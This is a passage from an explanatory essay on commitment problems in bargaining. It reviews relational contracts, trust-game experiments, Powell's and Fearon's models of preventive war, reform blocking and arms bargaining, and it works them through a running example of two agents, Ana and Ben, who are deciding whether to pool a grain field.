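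*The Political Coase Theorem* recounts how Douglass North and Barry Weingast interpreted the English revolution of 1688 in these terms. Before the revolution, the king had trouble borrowing because he could not commit to repaying, and he raised money by wasteful means such as selling monopolies. Afterwards, the king could no longer dissolve Parliament or dismiss judges at will, and Parliament controlled spending more closely. The removal of Charles I and James II made the threat of removing later kings believable.

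### Authority on loan inside organisations

Many promises inside a firm never reach a court, even though courts have authority over firms. A manager may promise to let an engineer choose the next project without an enforceable contract. Economists call such an agreement a *relational contract*. The parties keep it because they value the relationship.

In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy applied this idea to decision rights inside firms. They argued that because a boss can always overrule a subordinate, the boss can only lend these rights. They are worth something to the subordinate only if the boss has a reason not to take them back.

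Suppose a boss promises to approve whatever the engineer proposes. The engineer then searches harder for good ideas, which brings the boss 2 more units per period on average. Occasionally the engineer proposes something that would leave the boss 5 units worse off. Vetoing it would avoid that loss but end the extra effort for good. The boss keeps the promise if 5 is no more than 2δ/(1 − δ), that is, if δ is at least 5/7, the same threshold as for Ana's equal split.

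A boss who cannot tell good proposals from bad ones in advance is never tempted to veto a particular project. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy therefore concluded that what a boss knows affects the temptation to break the agreement, as well as the quality of decisions. Ana might likewise find it easier to keep a promise if she didn't know exactly how much each payment would cost her.

In *Power dynamics in organizations*, Li, Matouschek and Powell (2017) study how such loans change over time. A principal with formal authority deals repeatedly with an agent who prefers different projects and alone knows which projects are available. The principal can promise the agent more say in later decisions as a reward for proposing projects that suit the principal. Keeping that promise may eventually leave the agent with power that no longer benefits the firm. Li and colleagues find that entrenched power can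 therefore result from the best available agreement, and can explain why established firms miss new opportunities.

Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power in an Organization* (2017) illustrates the theory with the American retailer Sears. By the early 1990s, Sears's mail-order catalogue was losing a lot of money, and analysts had urged the company for years to put its resources into its shops. A firm that keeps such a division may be honouring a promise that benefited it earlier, though an outsider would see only waste. The example can't confirm the theory, since firms also keep failing divisions out of habit or poor judgement.

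The boss in these agreements never gives up formal authority and can end the loan if the engineer abuses it. The engineer can stop searching for good ideas if the boss breaks the promise. Ana and Ben's case differs in an important way, because Ben has nothing left to withhold once he has signed over his field.

An organisation that governs itself can't rely on a court. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Governance and Management of Autonomous Organizations*, point out that its members have to use relational or self-executing contracts instead. In their model, such an organisation cannot be autonomous, decentralised and efficient at once. Its best structure concentrates power and leaves members with unequal payoffs. This is discouraging for two agents that hope to merge as equals and rely on keeping each other in check.

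### An experiment with limited promises

The economists Sebastian Galiani, Gustavo Torrens and Maria Lucia Yanguas turned Acemoglu's argument into a game in *The Political Coase Theorem*. They recruited 160 students at a university in Argentina in 2012 and made half of them rulers and half citizens. The instructions used neutral labels, so the students didn't know the game was about politics.

A citizen chose an effort e between 0 and 1 and earned 0.5 + 2e points. The ruler could tax these earnings, up to the full amount. The citizen also received (1 − e²)/2 points for leisure, which the ruler couldn't tax. Full effort produced the highest total, 2.5 points, compared with 1 point for no effort.

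In each round, the citizen first promised the ruler a payment for giving up the power to tax. The ruler then either gave it up or kept it and promised a certain tax. After the citizen chose how much effort to make, the computer determined whether the promise was binding. If it wasn't, the player who had made it could choose a new amount.

The students played two practice rounds and four paid ones, and each point was worth about $5. They never had the same partner twice in a row and didn't know who their partner was. The experimenters varied only the chance that a promise would be binding, and each version produced 80 paid plays.

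| Which promises bind | Predicted total | Actual total | Rulers who gave up power | Ruler's average | Citizen's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.51 | 10% | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| The ruler's, with a 25% chance | 1.88 | 1.53 | 4% | 1.04 | 0.49 |
| The ruler's, with a 75% chance | 2.50 | 1.96 | 3% | 1.24 | 0.72 |
| The citizen's, always | 2.50 | 2.01 | 51% | 1.11 | 0.90 |

Strong commitment by either side raised the total. Compared with no commitment, a 75% chance that the ruler's promise would be binding raised it by about 0.44 points, and a fully binding promise from the citizen raised it by about 0.50. A 25% chance made no measurable difference, although the theory predicted a large gain. If the same holds outside the laboratory, Ben should expect little benefit from a court that enforces promises only occasionally.

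When no promises were binding, the players did better than the theory predicted, mainly because citizens worked even though they had little prospect of keeping the proceeds, not because rulers were honest. Rulers who kept their power took 0.98 of the roughly 1.01 points their citizens earned on average, or about 96%. The citizens who worked would have done slightly better by not working.

In eight of those 80 plays, the ruler gave up power even though the citizen's promise wasn't binding. The citizens then worked almost as hard as they could. They had promised the rulers 1.62 points on average and gave them 0.59. They could have given nothing, so some of them cared about more than their own points. These rulers received less on average than those who kept their power, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

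The version in which the citizen's promise always held tested whether people will give up power in exchange for a reliable payment. About half the rulers did, and those pairs reached 2.49 of the possible 2.5 points. The theory predicted that every ruler would accept an offer worth 0.5, but rulers who accepted had been offered 1.19 on average, and those who refused had been offered 0.74. The refusals may have been partly a punishment for greed, but they were also sensible, because these rulers earned 1.02 by keeping their power.

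Because partners changed after every round, this experiment is close to the one-round game. It supports the claim that an agent with full control takes nearly everything if nothing binds it. It can't show how patient Ana must be for the prospect of later rounds to make her keep her promise.

*The Political Coase Theorem* reviews an experiment by Juergen Bracht and Nick Feltovich in which one player decided whether to invest, and the other then controlled the proceeds and could share them or keep them all. The second player could put money into escrow beforehand and would lose it by keeping everything. Only a large deposit led players to invest and share. Ana could use the same method if a third party held the deposit and she couldn't take it back.

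### What people return when nothing forces them to

Bracht and Feltovich's game is a version of the *trust game*, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. In the original, two strangers each receive $10. The first may send any part of it to the second, and the experimenters triple whatever the first sends. The second then decides how much to send back. The players never learn who the other is and play only once, so a selfish second player would return nothing, and a first player who expected this would send nothing.

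Of the 32 first players who had no information about earlier games, 30 trusted the second player enough to send money. They sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, a loss of 50 cents.

A 2011 meta-analysis by Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin covered 162 later versions of the game, with more than 23,000 participants. First players sent about half of what they had, and second players returned about 37% of the money available to them. If the amount sent is tripled, each dollar sent brings back about $1.11, a small profit.

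The same percentage would not be enough for Ben. His 30 units and the 40 from joint use give Ana 70 units to share, and 37% of that is about 26, so he would lose about 4 units by trusting her. This comparison is rough because Johnson and Mislin found that the share people return depends partly on how much the experimenters multiply the amount sent.

The second player has complete control of the money and faces no punishment within the game, so the results are evidence against the assumption that an agent in Ana's position always keeps everything. If she dislikes unfairness or breaking her word, that dislike is part of her utility function, and she may pay Ben because she prefers to.

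Relying on this would be risky for Ben. An average return of 37% can combine generous players with others who return nothing, and the Ana he gives his field to could be either kind. The sums in these experiments are also small, and the second player gives up money only once. If Ana had permanent power, she would have to give up grain in every period for as long as the agreement lasts.

Suppose breaking her promise would make Ana feel guilty once, and that this would be as bad for her as losing k units. In a single round, she would honour any payment up to k. If she has permanent power, she loses p/(1 − δ) by paying p forever, so she honours only payments up to k(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, guilt as bad as losing 100 units would support a payment of 10. The guilt would have to be as bad as losing 300 units before Ben could count on getting even his original 30. Patience made Ana more reliable when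 her power was lent, but it makes her less reliable when her power is permanent, because a patient agent gives more weight to later payments.

If she felt guilty in every period in which she failed to pay, guilt worth 30 units each time would be enough at any discount factor. A game in which the second player decides only once can't show whether guilt recurs like this or fades after the first breach.

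## What happens before one agent gains decisive power

Ben can keep his field if he doesn't trust Ana. But sometimes one side's power will grow no matter what the other agrees to, perhaps because its economy is expanding faster. The other side then has to decide whether to act while it still can. It might start a war, stage a coup or block a useful reform, and each of these wastes something the two could have shared.

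Two agents can end up in a wasteful fight even when neither has secrets and some peaceful division would leave both better off. The weakening agent may refuse that division because it expects the other to demand better terms later.

### Fighting a rival before it grows

Suppose two states divide a pie of size 1 every period, and δ is 0.9. All the pies from today onward are then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the states fight, the winner gets every pie from then on, and the declining state pays a one-off cost of 1. It would win today with probability 0.7, so fighting now is worth

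0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

If it waits, its chance of winning falls to p next period and stays there. Suppose the rising state makes the offers from then on, and offers only just enough to prevent a fight. From next period, the declining state can then expect 10p − 1, which is worth 0.9 × (10p − 1) today. The most it can get today is the whole pie, so waiting is worth at most

1 + 0.9 × (10p − 1) = 0.1 + 9p.

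This is less than 6 if p is below 5.9/9, or about 0.656. So if the declining state's chances fall from 70% to 65%, it will fight even if the rising state offers it all of today's pie.

Now suppose that the rising state also loses 1 by fighting, and that p will be 0.4. If they fight today, the declining state can expect 6 and the rising state 2. Both would prefer an enforceable treaty that gave them 7 and 3. But by fighting next period the rising state could expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, which is worth 4.5 today, so it would not stick to a treaty worth only 3. It also can't make up the difference in advance, because it has only one pie to give today.

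### Powell's condition

In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) found this reasoning in several models of war, coups and party politics, and turned it into a general condition. The condition applies to stochastic games, in which the situation can change from one period to the next by chance or because of what the players do. Both players know the current situation and everything that has happened so far. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own plan.

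Powell proved that every equilibrium is inefficient if each efficient path contains some point at which, for one player i and the other player j,

δ·E[Mᵢ(next)] − Mᵢ(now) > B − [Mᵢ(now) + Mⱼ(now)].

The terms mean the following:

- An efficient path is a course of play whose outcome is Pareto efficient.
- Mᵢ(now) is player i's guaranteed payoff, the most it can be sure of getting from now on, whatever the other player does. In the example, this is what it can expect from fighting. Mⱼ(now) is the same for player j.
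- E[Mᵢ(next)] is the average value of player i's guaranteed payoff at the start of next period, given what the players know now.
- B is the most that the two players can get in total from now on, with later payoffs discounted to today's value.

The left side is the expected shift in player i's power over one period, and the right side is the surplus. So waste is unavoidable if one player's power is about to grow by more than the surplus.

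To prove this, Powell scales the payoffs so that no player gets less than 0 in any period on an efficient path. Player i therefore gets at least 0 today. From the next period on, it must get at least its guaranteed payoff, or it would abandon the path. That leaves player j with at most B − δ·E[Mᵢ(next)]. If the condition holds, Mⱼ(now) is larger than this, so player j does better by abandoning the path immediately. If every efficient path has a point where the condition holds, none of them can be an equilibrium.

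Because the proof makes no assumption about who makes the offers, it gives a lower threshold than the calculation above. If fighting costs each state 1, their guaranteed payoffs today are 6 and 2, and the surplus is 2. The rising state's guaranteed payoff next period will be 10 × (1 − p) − 1, or 9 − 10p. The condition is then 0.9 × (9 − 10p) − 2 > 2, which holds if p is below about 0.456.

| Declining state's chance of winning next period | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting if the rising state makes the offers | Most it can get by waiting under any procedure |
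|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| 0.65 | 6 | 5.95 | 7.75 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

If the chance will be 0.5, the states can still avoid war by letting the declining state make the later offers. If it will be 0.4, no way of bargaining over the pies can prevent war.

The condition never holds in a game that repeats unchanged, because nobody's guaranteed payoff grows. This fits the earlier finding that patient agents can cooperate when they meet repeatedly on the same terms. Such games also have inefficient equilibria, but Powell considers these a weak explanation of real conflicts, since the players could have settled on a better equilibrium. When his condition holds, no efficient equilibrium exists.

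### Wars, rebellions and coups

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* uses a similar model to explain preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival before the rival becomes stronger. One state makes a demand every period, and the other either accepts it or fights. The states know each other's aims, which never change. The declining state fights because it would otherwise have to accept much worse terms later, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack.

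Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple version in which war destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ, sufficiently patient states will fight when

Δ·(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a fifth of the total, Δ must be above 0.25, which is a large change for a single period. Powell has suggested that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause wars in this way, though he admits it's hard to find realistic numbers for such a simple model. On the other hand, Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if Taylor was right about the motive, power may not have been shifting as fast as the model requires.

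Powell points out that hesitating can also have the same effect as a shift in power, because a state that talks instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Meeting repeatedly does not help them, because whoever is shot cannot punish the other later. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. He notes that even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking, they didn't think it made war inevitable. He finds it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other disputes harder to settle, because it leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep.

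In Fearon's model of civil war, which Powell also analyses, a government and a rebel group bargain over a region. The government is usually strong, and the rebels then have to accept whatever it offers. Occasionally a shock weakens the government for a while, and the rebels can fight.

Suppose control of the region is worth 1 per period, δ is 0.9 and the government is weak in one period out of ten. During a war, each side gets 0.3 per period. Each period of fighting gives the government a 10% chance of winning and the rebels a 10% chance of seceding with the whole region. Otherwise the war continues.

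The rebels can expect about 5.2 in total if they fight whenever they can. A weak government can give them the whole region for one period, which is worth 1. But from next period, when it will probably be strong again, it can secure about 6.4 of the 10 for itself. It can therefore credibly promise the rebels at most 3.6 from then on, which is worth about 3.3 today. Its best credible offer is worth 4.3, so the rebels fight. The war lasts five periods on average. The war and any later rebellions waste about 1.7 of the original 10.

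Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson apply similar reasoning to democracy. In their model, a rich elite and a poor majority compete for control of the state. A coup or a revolution destroys part of that period's income, so it is worthwhile only in bad times, such as a severe recession. If the poor are in power then, they can give the rich only so much at once, because taxes can't go below zero. To prevent a coup, they would also like to promise low taxes for years. But once normal times return, the threat of a coup disappears and the poor will raise taxes again. The rich foresee this and stage the coup while they can.

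If the rich are in power in bad times, they face the same difficulty in reverse, because they cannot credibly promise to share their wealth once the threat of revolution has passed. They can instead avoid a revolution by giving the poor the vote, because the poor then hold power themselves and don't have to rely on a promise. Under some conditions, the country keeps switching between democracy and rule by the elite.

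Acemoglu and Robinson considered only strategies that depend on the current situation, which limits how harshly one group can punish another for breaking a promise. Powell allows harsher punishments and finds that coups can still be unavoidable. His condition is identical to the original one in Fearon's civil war model, and it nearly or exactly matches those in the other models once he simplifies some details. These matches are good evidence that the models share a mechanism, which also covers parties that lock in their policies before losing office. They are weaker evidence that the mechanism caused any particular war or coup. Powell says that the models take the shifts in power as given, and that researchers still need to explain where they come from.

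### When the agreement itself moves the power

In the models so far, power shifts because of outside events, but in a merger the agreement itself causes the shift. The closest parallel is another model by Fearon, from 1996, in which two states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. Each period, one state demands more territory and the other gives way or fights. As Powell explains, Fearon found that the states never fight if small concessions cause only small changes in power. The first state always demands as much as the other will give up without fighting.

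Suppose each state starts with half the territory, its chance of winning a war equals its share, δ is 0.9, and war would cost the state that makes the concessions 1. Its rival can then take another hundredth of the territory every period. After 40 periods the rival has nine tenths, fighting is no longer worth anything to the other state, and the rival takes the rest. Nothing is wasted, but the losing state loses everything, even though it would never have done better by fighting. At the start, what it will receive along the way is worth 4, exactly what it could have expected from an immediate war.

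Giving up territory can lead to war if it suddenly makes the other state much stronger, as it may when the territory contains a mountain pass. In Fearon's version, even a small jump in power leads to war if the states are patient enough and the stronger one is dissatisfied with its share. Powell shows that this depends on war causing a fixed loss, which becomes negligible compared with everything at stake in the future. If war instead destroys a fraction d of the total, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) for war to be certain. That is 0.25 if war destroys a fifth, and Powell thinks such large jumps are less plausible.

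The shift in power is largest when Ben gives Ana everything at once. We can derive the condition for him to do so from Powell's inequality by treating the transfer and Ana's payment as two steps, with no discounting between them. If Ben lends her one harvest, her guaranteed payoff rises by 70 units, because she could keep all 100 this period instead of only her own 30. The surplus from cooperating forever is 40/(1 − δ), so the shift exceeds the surplus if δ is below 3/7, the same threshold as before. If he signs over his field, her guaranteed payoff rises by 70 units in every period, or 70/(1 − δ) in total. This exceeds the surplus at any δ, so he keeps the field.

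Ana could try to buy the field outright. At δ = 0.9, Ben's future harvests are worth 300 units to him, and owning the field would be worth 700 to her. Any price in between would benefit them both, and because she would pay it all at once, she would have no later payments to withhold. But she has only 30 units this period, so she would have to borrow most of the price.

Dai gives an example in which the stronger side cannot make a binding agreement that would spare both sides a war. Country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. If they could enforce agreements, they could avoid that cost by rolling a ten-sided die that gives A the victory on nine of its ten numbers. Without enforcement, A could still attack after losing the roll and would win nine times out of ten, so B's total risk of conquest would rise from 90% to 99%.

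B does better to fight at once if its independence is worth more than $10 trillion to it. Fighting gives it a 10% chance of survival at a cost of $1 trillion. Rolling the die gives it a 1% chance at an average cost of $0.1 trillion, because the war then happens only one time in ten.

The countries could instead agree that B surrenders in return for compensation for the one-in-ten chance that it would have survived. But surrendering makes A even stronger, and once A has taken over, B can't stop it from seizing the compensation. The die roll fails because it doesn't change who is stronger, so A can ignore a result it dislikes.

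Powell argues that war is like a lottery that also does damage, so both sides would always prefer a lottery with the same odds and no damage, even if they are fighting over something they can't divide, such as a holy site. Some scholars see indivisible goods as a separate cause of war, but Powell argues that the obstacle is again commitment, because the loser of the lottery could still go to war. He compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

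### Refusing a useful reform

An agent that fears losing power can also cause waste by leaving things as they are. Busch and Muthoo (2025), in *Power and Inefficient Institutions*, consider two parties who could agree on a reform that benefits them overall but changes their bargaining power over another issue. The parties cannot make binding promises about that issue, and neither can pay the other enough in advance.

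The main example is a village in which a landlord owns most of the land, employs the villagers and lends them money. Small farms are often more productive than large ones, so dividing up the land could increase total output. But the villagers would then depend less on the landlord, who would have to offer better wages and cheaper loans. The villagers can't credibly promise not to use their stronger position, and they are too poor to compensate the landlord in advance.

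Suppose the landlord now gets 16 units a year, 8 from the land and 8 from wages and loans, and the villagers get 2. After a reform, the land would produce 10 units, and agreements on wages and loans would produce another 10. If the reform gave both sides equal bargaining power, they would split the second 10 evenly. Even if the villagers gave the landlord everything the land produced, the landlord would get only 10 + 5 = 15, and so would refuse the reform. A division of 17 and 3 would benefit both sides, but the landlord could not rely on the villagers to accept it after the reform.

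The landlord would agree to the reform with an income of 14 instead of 16, or if the land would produce 12 units after the reform instead of 10. Busch and Muthoo conclude that useful reforms are more likely when the gains are large and the parties' bargaining power is fairly equal both before and after the reform. Parties who start as equals may still fail to agree if the reform would make one of them much weaker on an important issue. Ben is in this position when he decides whether to give up his field.

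The loss that prevents an agreement can be tiny. In another of Busch and Muthoo's examples, two competing firms could save money by doing their research together, which would raise their combined expected profit from 0.117 to 0.120. But the firm with lower production costs would have to share any breakthrough, so its expected profit would fall from 0.08502 to 0.08497 even if its rival paid for all the research. It refuses because the firms cannot legally agree to share their later profits and it cannot charge its rival a fee in advance. These examples illustrate the theory but don't test it, and landlords may have other reasons to oppose reform.

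### Bargaining over power itself

The main objection to Powell's argument is that the rising side could agree to become less powerful. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, points out that most models let states bargain over territory or money but not over weapons, troops or anything else that decides who would win a war. He takes a two-period model in which a rapid shift in power leads to war and proves that if the states can also negotiate over military resources, they never fight, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been.

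In the example with the pies, the rising state could give up enough weapons to keep its rival's chance of winning at 0.66 instead of letting it fall to 0.4. If it also offered all of today's pie, the declining state could expect 6.04 from waiting, slightly more than the 6 it could expect from fighting. The rising state would get about 4, twice what it could expect from a war today. It doesn't have to promise to be generous later, because it won't be strong enough to demand better terms.

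States have made agreements of this kind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the growth of the United States Navy and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, a French foreign minister kept the navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. After the Second World War, France and Germany placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly to prevent either from secretly preparing for war.

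Chadefaux thinks there are many more cases that historians can't see, because states often avoid building up power that would alarm their rivals. He may be right, but relying on unseen cases makes his theory harder to test. A lack of recorded agreements could mean either that states rarely bargain over power or that they do it without formal negotiations.

Chadefaux's result also requires that the rising side be able to give up power in suitable amounts. This is difficult when the power comes from knowledge or experience, or when it arrives all at once, as with a country's first nuclear weapon. He argues that a state can still weaken itself by giving up weapons or territory, because knowledge and morale usually need them to be effective. This argument is weaker for an agent whose main advantage is knowledge that others cannot take away.

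Other parties can also prevent an agreement. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others, so it may prefer to fight that neighbour instead. Chadefaux shows this in a model with three states, though he rules out alliances, and allowing them might change the result. Domestic politics can create similar problems, because a government may lose support by giving up power, or a new leader may abandon the agreement. In 1930, the Japanese prime minister Osachi Hamaguchi was the target of an assassination attempt after signing a treaty that limited the navy.

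A merger depends most on whether the agents can give up power without losing too much of what they want. In Chadefaux's first result, weapons affect only who would win, and territory affects only how well off the states are. He then considers a single good that affects both. Fearon had found that states can still avoid war in this case by making gradual concessions, but he assumed that they discount the future equally. Chadefaux shows that they may fight if the declining state cares more about the future than the rising one does. The declining state wants a lot of territory now so that it will still be strong later, while its impatient rival doesn't want to give up territory today for later gains.

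Ana and Ben's grain is also a good of this kind, since any grain that Ben keeps for protection adds nothing to the pool.

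## Handing over part of the power and keeping the rest

If Ana is too impatient to honour a full transfer, Ben can lend her part of each harvest and store the rest where she can't reach it. Because he keeps control of that share, they lose part of the surplus.

### How much Ben can safely lend

Suppose Ben lends t units every period and Ana pays him p. As before, he stops lending for good if she ever withholds the payment. Let S stand for 40·√(t/30), the surplus from joint use. Ana has 30 + t + S − p in every period if she pays. If she doesn't, she has 30 + t + S once and 30 from then on. She therefore pays only if

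(30 + t + S − p)/(1 − δ) ≥ 30 + t + S + 30δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

p ≤ δ·(t + S).

Ben won't lend t units for less than t in return, so a transfer is sustainable only if t ≤ δ·(t + S), or

t·(1 − δ) ≤ δ·40·√(t/30).

Dividing both sides by √t and then squaring gives the largest sustainable transfer, up to the 30 units Ben has:

t = (160/3)·(δ/(1 − δ))².

At δ = 0.3, this is about 9.8 units. Joint use then adds 22.9 of the possible 40 units, and the other 17.1 are lost.

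| δ | Most Ben can lend | Surplus realised | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 34.1 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| 0.3 | 9.8 | 22.9 | 17.1 |
| 0.4 | 23.7 | 35.6 | 4.4 |
| 3/7 or more | 30 | 40 | 0 |

Keeping some grain back works because it reduces Ana's temptation faster than it reduces the surplus. At δ = 0.3, lending a third of the harvest instead of all of it cuts what she could take from Ben by two thirds but cuts the surplus by less than half.

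This result depends on the square root. If every unit Ben lent added the same 4/3 units, the temptation and the surplus would shrink in proportion, and a small loan would be no safer than a full one. Keeping control of some units would also be useless if joint use produced nothing until all 30 units were in the pool.

The table shows the most Ben can lend, but he has little reason to lend that much, because at that limit Ana gives back exactly what he lent and keeps the whole surplus. If Ben chooses the t that is best for him, he lends only a quarter as much, about 2.4 units. The surplus is then 11.4 units, and he gets 1.7 of them. No transfer can get him half the surplus unless δ is above 0.5.

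The calculation also assumes that Ana can't use the pool to break into Ben's store. Any other form of control Ben keeps works only if he would still want to use it after Ana has broken her promise, and if she can't take it from him.

### Limiting what Ana may decide

Ben could hand over all his grain but restrict what Ana does with it. The economist Bengt Holmström studied this arrangement, in which a principal lets a better-informed agent choose freely from a limited set of options, called a *delegation set*.

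Suppose Ana and Ben pool their land, and Ana decides how much of it to sow with wheat. Each season she learns what share would be best for Ben, which is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. She always wants 20 percentage points more wheat than that. Let Ben's loss be the square of the distance, in percentage points, from his best share. If Ana chooses freely, his loss is 400 every season. If he fixes the share at 50%, his average loss is 833. His best option is to let her choose any share up to 80%, which lowers his average loss to 293.

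In one season out of five, however, more than 80% wheat would be best for Ben, and the limit prevents Ana from sowing what both of them want. The limit also becomes less useful as their aims diverge. If she wanted 50 points more wheat than he did, he would do best to fix the share at 50% and ignore what she knows.

Holmström's theory assumes that the agent respects the limit. If Ana sows 95% anyway, Ben may not want to plough up the crop, since he would lose his share too. He does better with a limit that needs no punishment, such as giving her only enough wheat seed for 80% of the land, which works as long as she can't get seed elsewhere.

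### Keeping the right to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. Giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control.

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned a simplified version of this model into a card game. A principal and an agent must choose one of 36 cards. One card is face up and gives each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, the principal's favourite gives 40 points to the principal and 20 to the agent, the agent's favourite gives 40 to the agent and 35 to the principal, and the other 33 give nothing.

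Each player can search by spending 25·E² points to learn all the cards with probability E. The player without the right to decide then recommends a card, and the other player chooses one.

If the principal keeps the right to decide, theory predicts that the principal will learn the cards 45% of the time and the agent 35% of the time. A principal who has learned nothing should follow the agent's recommendation. The agent's favourite is therefore chosen in 0.55 × 0.35, or about 19%, of rounds, even though the principal has all the formal authority.

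The principal can expect 23.3 points from keeping the right to decide and 25.6 from giving it away. An agent with that right searches harder, and the principal loses only 5 points when the agent's favourite replaces their own. If the agent's favourite were worth 20 points to the principal instead of 35, the principal could expect 20.1 points from keeping the right and 17.3 from giving it away.

Ben might hand over the daily running of the pool and keep the right to overrule Ana. But if only she knows how the pool works, that right may be of little use. Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority to a subordinate, including an overloaded superior and urgent decisions. After a breach, Ben might not want to take over, because he would be choosing at random. And if Ana ignores his orders, he needs a court or some force of his own to make her obey.

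### Control that changes hands

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton studied contracts that transfer control when a signal appears that both sides can observe. Loans work this way, since a creditor may take over a firm that misses its payments.

Suppose Ben pays for a mill that Ana runs. Good and bad years are equally likely. Running the mill gives Ana satisfaction worth 30 units of grain to her in any year, but she has no grain of her own. Ben gets 40 units if the mill runs in a good year, 5 if it runs in a bad year and 45 if it closes and he sells the equipment. Their combined payoff is higher in good years if the mill runs (70 versus 45) and in bad years if it closes (45 versus 35).

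- If Ana always has control, she wants to run the mill every year. Ben can pay her 30 units to close it in a bad year, which leaves him with 15. His average is 27.5.
- If Ben always has control, he closes the mill even in good years, because Ana can't pay him to keep it open. He gets 45, but a good year then wastes 25 units.
- If Ben gets control only in bad years, the mill runs exactly when it should. He averages 42.5, and nothing is wasted.

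If Ben could earn 40 units by investing elsewhere, he would refuse to leave Ana in permanent control but would agree to take control only in bad years. He would want to use that control, since closing the mill in a bad year brings him 45 units instead of 5.

The weak points are the signal and the handover. If Ana keeps the accounts, she can report a good year every time. Even if the signal is accurate, someone has to remove her from the mill. A court can enforce a handover against a firm, but not against an agent that already has decisive power.

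### Vetoes and hostages

In Nash's original bargaining problem, each party had a veto, and Ben could try to keep his. Suppose he signs over his whole field, but the joint work that adds 40 units per season needs a key that only he has, and he uses it only after Ana has given him his share. If they fail to agree, she has the 60 units from both fields and he has nothing. If they split the 40 units equally, she gets 80 and he gets 20.

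Ben's threat to withhold the key is believable, because he loses nothing by refusing when Ana won't pay. But he had 30 units before he signed anything away, so the veto doesn't protect him enough. To match that, he would need three quarters of the 40 units, or he would have to keep land that yields at least 10 units along with the key. Ana may also find a way to do the joint work without the key.

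A veto that destroys everything is less useful than it looks. If Ben could burn the whole pool, he would still prefer an offer of 1 unit to nothing, so Ana would have little reason to offer more unless she thought he would burn the pool out of anger. A veto can also do harm when both sides behave well, as the right to insist on a coin toss did in Börgers and Postl's example.

Ana could instead give Ben something she will lose if she breaks her promise. The economist Oliver Williamson called such a pledge a hostage. In his example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should send the less attractive one as a hostage, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her. A good hostage is therefore worth a lot to the agent who gives it and little to the agent who holds it.

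That creates a problem if a promise is broken. Suppose Ana and Ben trade only once, she owes him 50 units of grain, and he holds an heirloom worth 50 units to her and nothing to him. If breaking her promise meant losing the heirloom for good, she would have no reason to break it. But once she has kept the grain, Ben would gain by selling the heirloom back to her. If they split the gain from that sale equally, Ana pays only 25 units and has saved 25 by cheating. She would keep her promise only if the heirloom were worth at least 100 units to her.

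A third party who destroyed the heirloom automatically after a breach would lower the requirement back to 50. Whoever holds it must also keep it out of Ana's reach. A hostage may be wasteful even if she keeps her word, since she can't use it in the meantime, which matters much more for a plough than for an heirloom.

### Handing over in stages

Ben could sign over his field one strip at a time and stop as soon as Ana breaks her promise, but each strip reduces what she would lose by breaking it. Suppose δ is 0.9, she has promised him at least 30 units per period, and he keeps lending her the harvest from the land he still owns. Once she owns land that yields a units per period, she can count on 30 + a + 40·√(a/30) without him. When a reaches about 11.7, that income is 66.7 units, she will no longer honour a payment of 30, and any further strip makes things worse for Ben.

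He also can't rely on threatening to withhold the last strip. Once Ana has received it, she has no reason to keep her side of the agreement, so the agreement fails at the last strip and then, by the same reasoning, at each earlier one. The same thing happens when both know which period is the last.

Transferring the field in stages works much better if Ana pays for each strip in full when she gets it. She couldn't afford the whole field in one period, but she can buy it gradually as her income grows. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, land that yields 1 unit per period, starting next period, is worth 9 units to Ben today and at least 15 to Ana, and we set the price at 10.

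| Period | Ana's income before she buys | Land she buys (yield per period) | Her total from Ben's field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 45.6 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 57.7 | 5.8 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 70.0 | 7.0 | 20.3 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 8.3 | 28.7 |
| 6 | 97.7 | 1.3 | 30.0 |

Ana goes without grain for five periods and owns everything after the sixth. Ben has received 300 units and no longer depends on a promise. The waste ends in the seventh period, when the pool reaches its full output. But the two must exchange land and grain at the same moment, because the other would cheat whoever moved first on the last strip.

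This solution is a sale rather than a merger. It suits Ben because he cares only about grain, which Ana can give him. If he cared how the pool was used, such as whether it fed a particular village, no advance payment could replace his say over it. He also has to protect his 300 units from Ana, who now controls all the land. Dai's defeated country faced the same problem with its compensation.

### Locking in a policy before losing office

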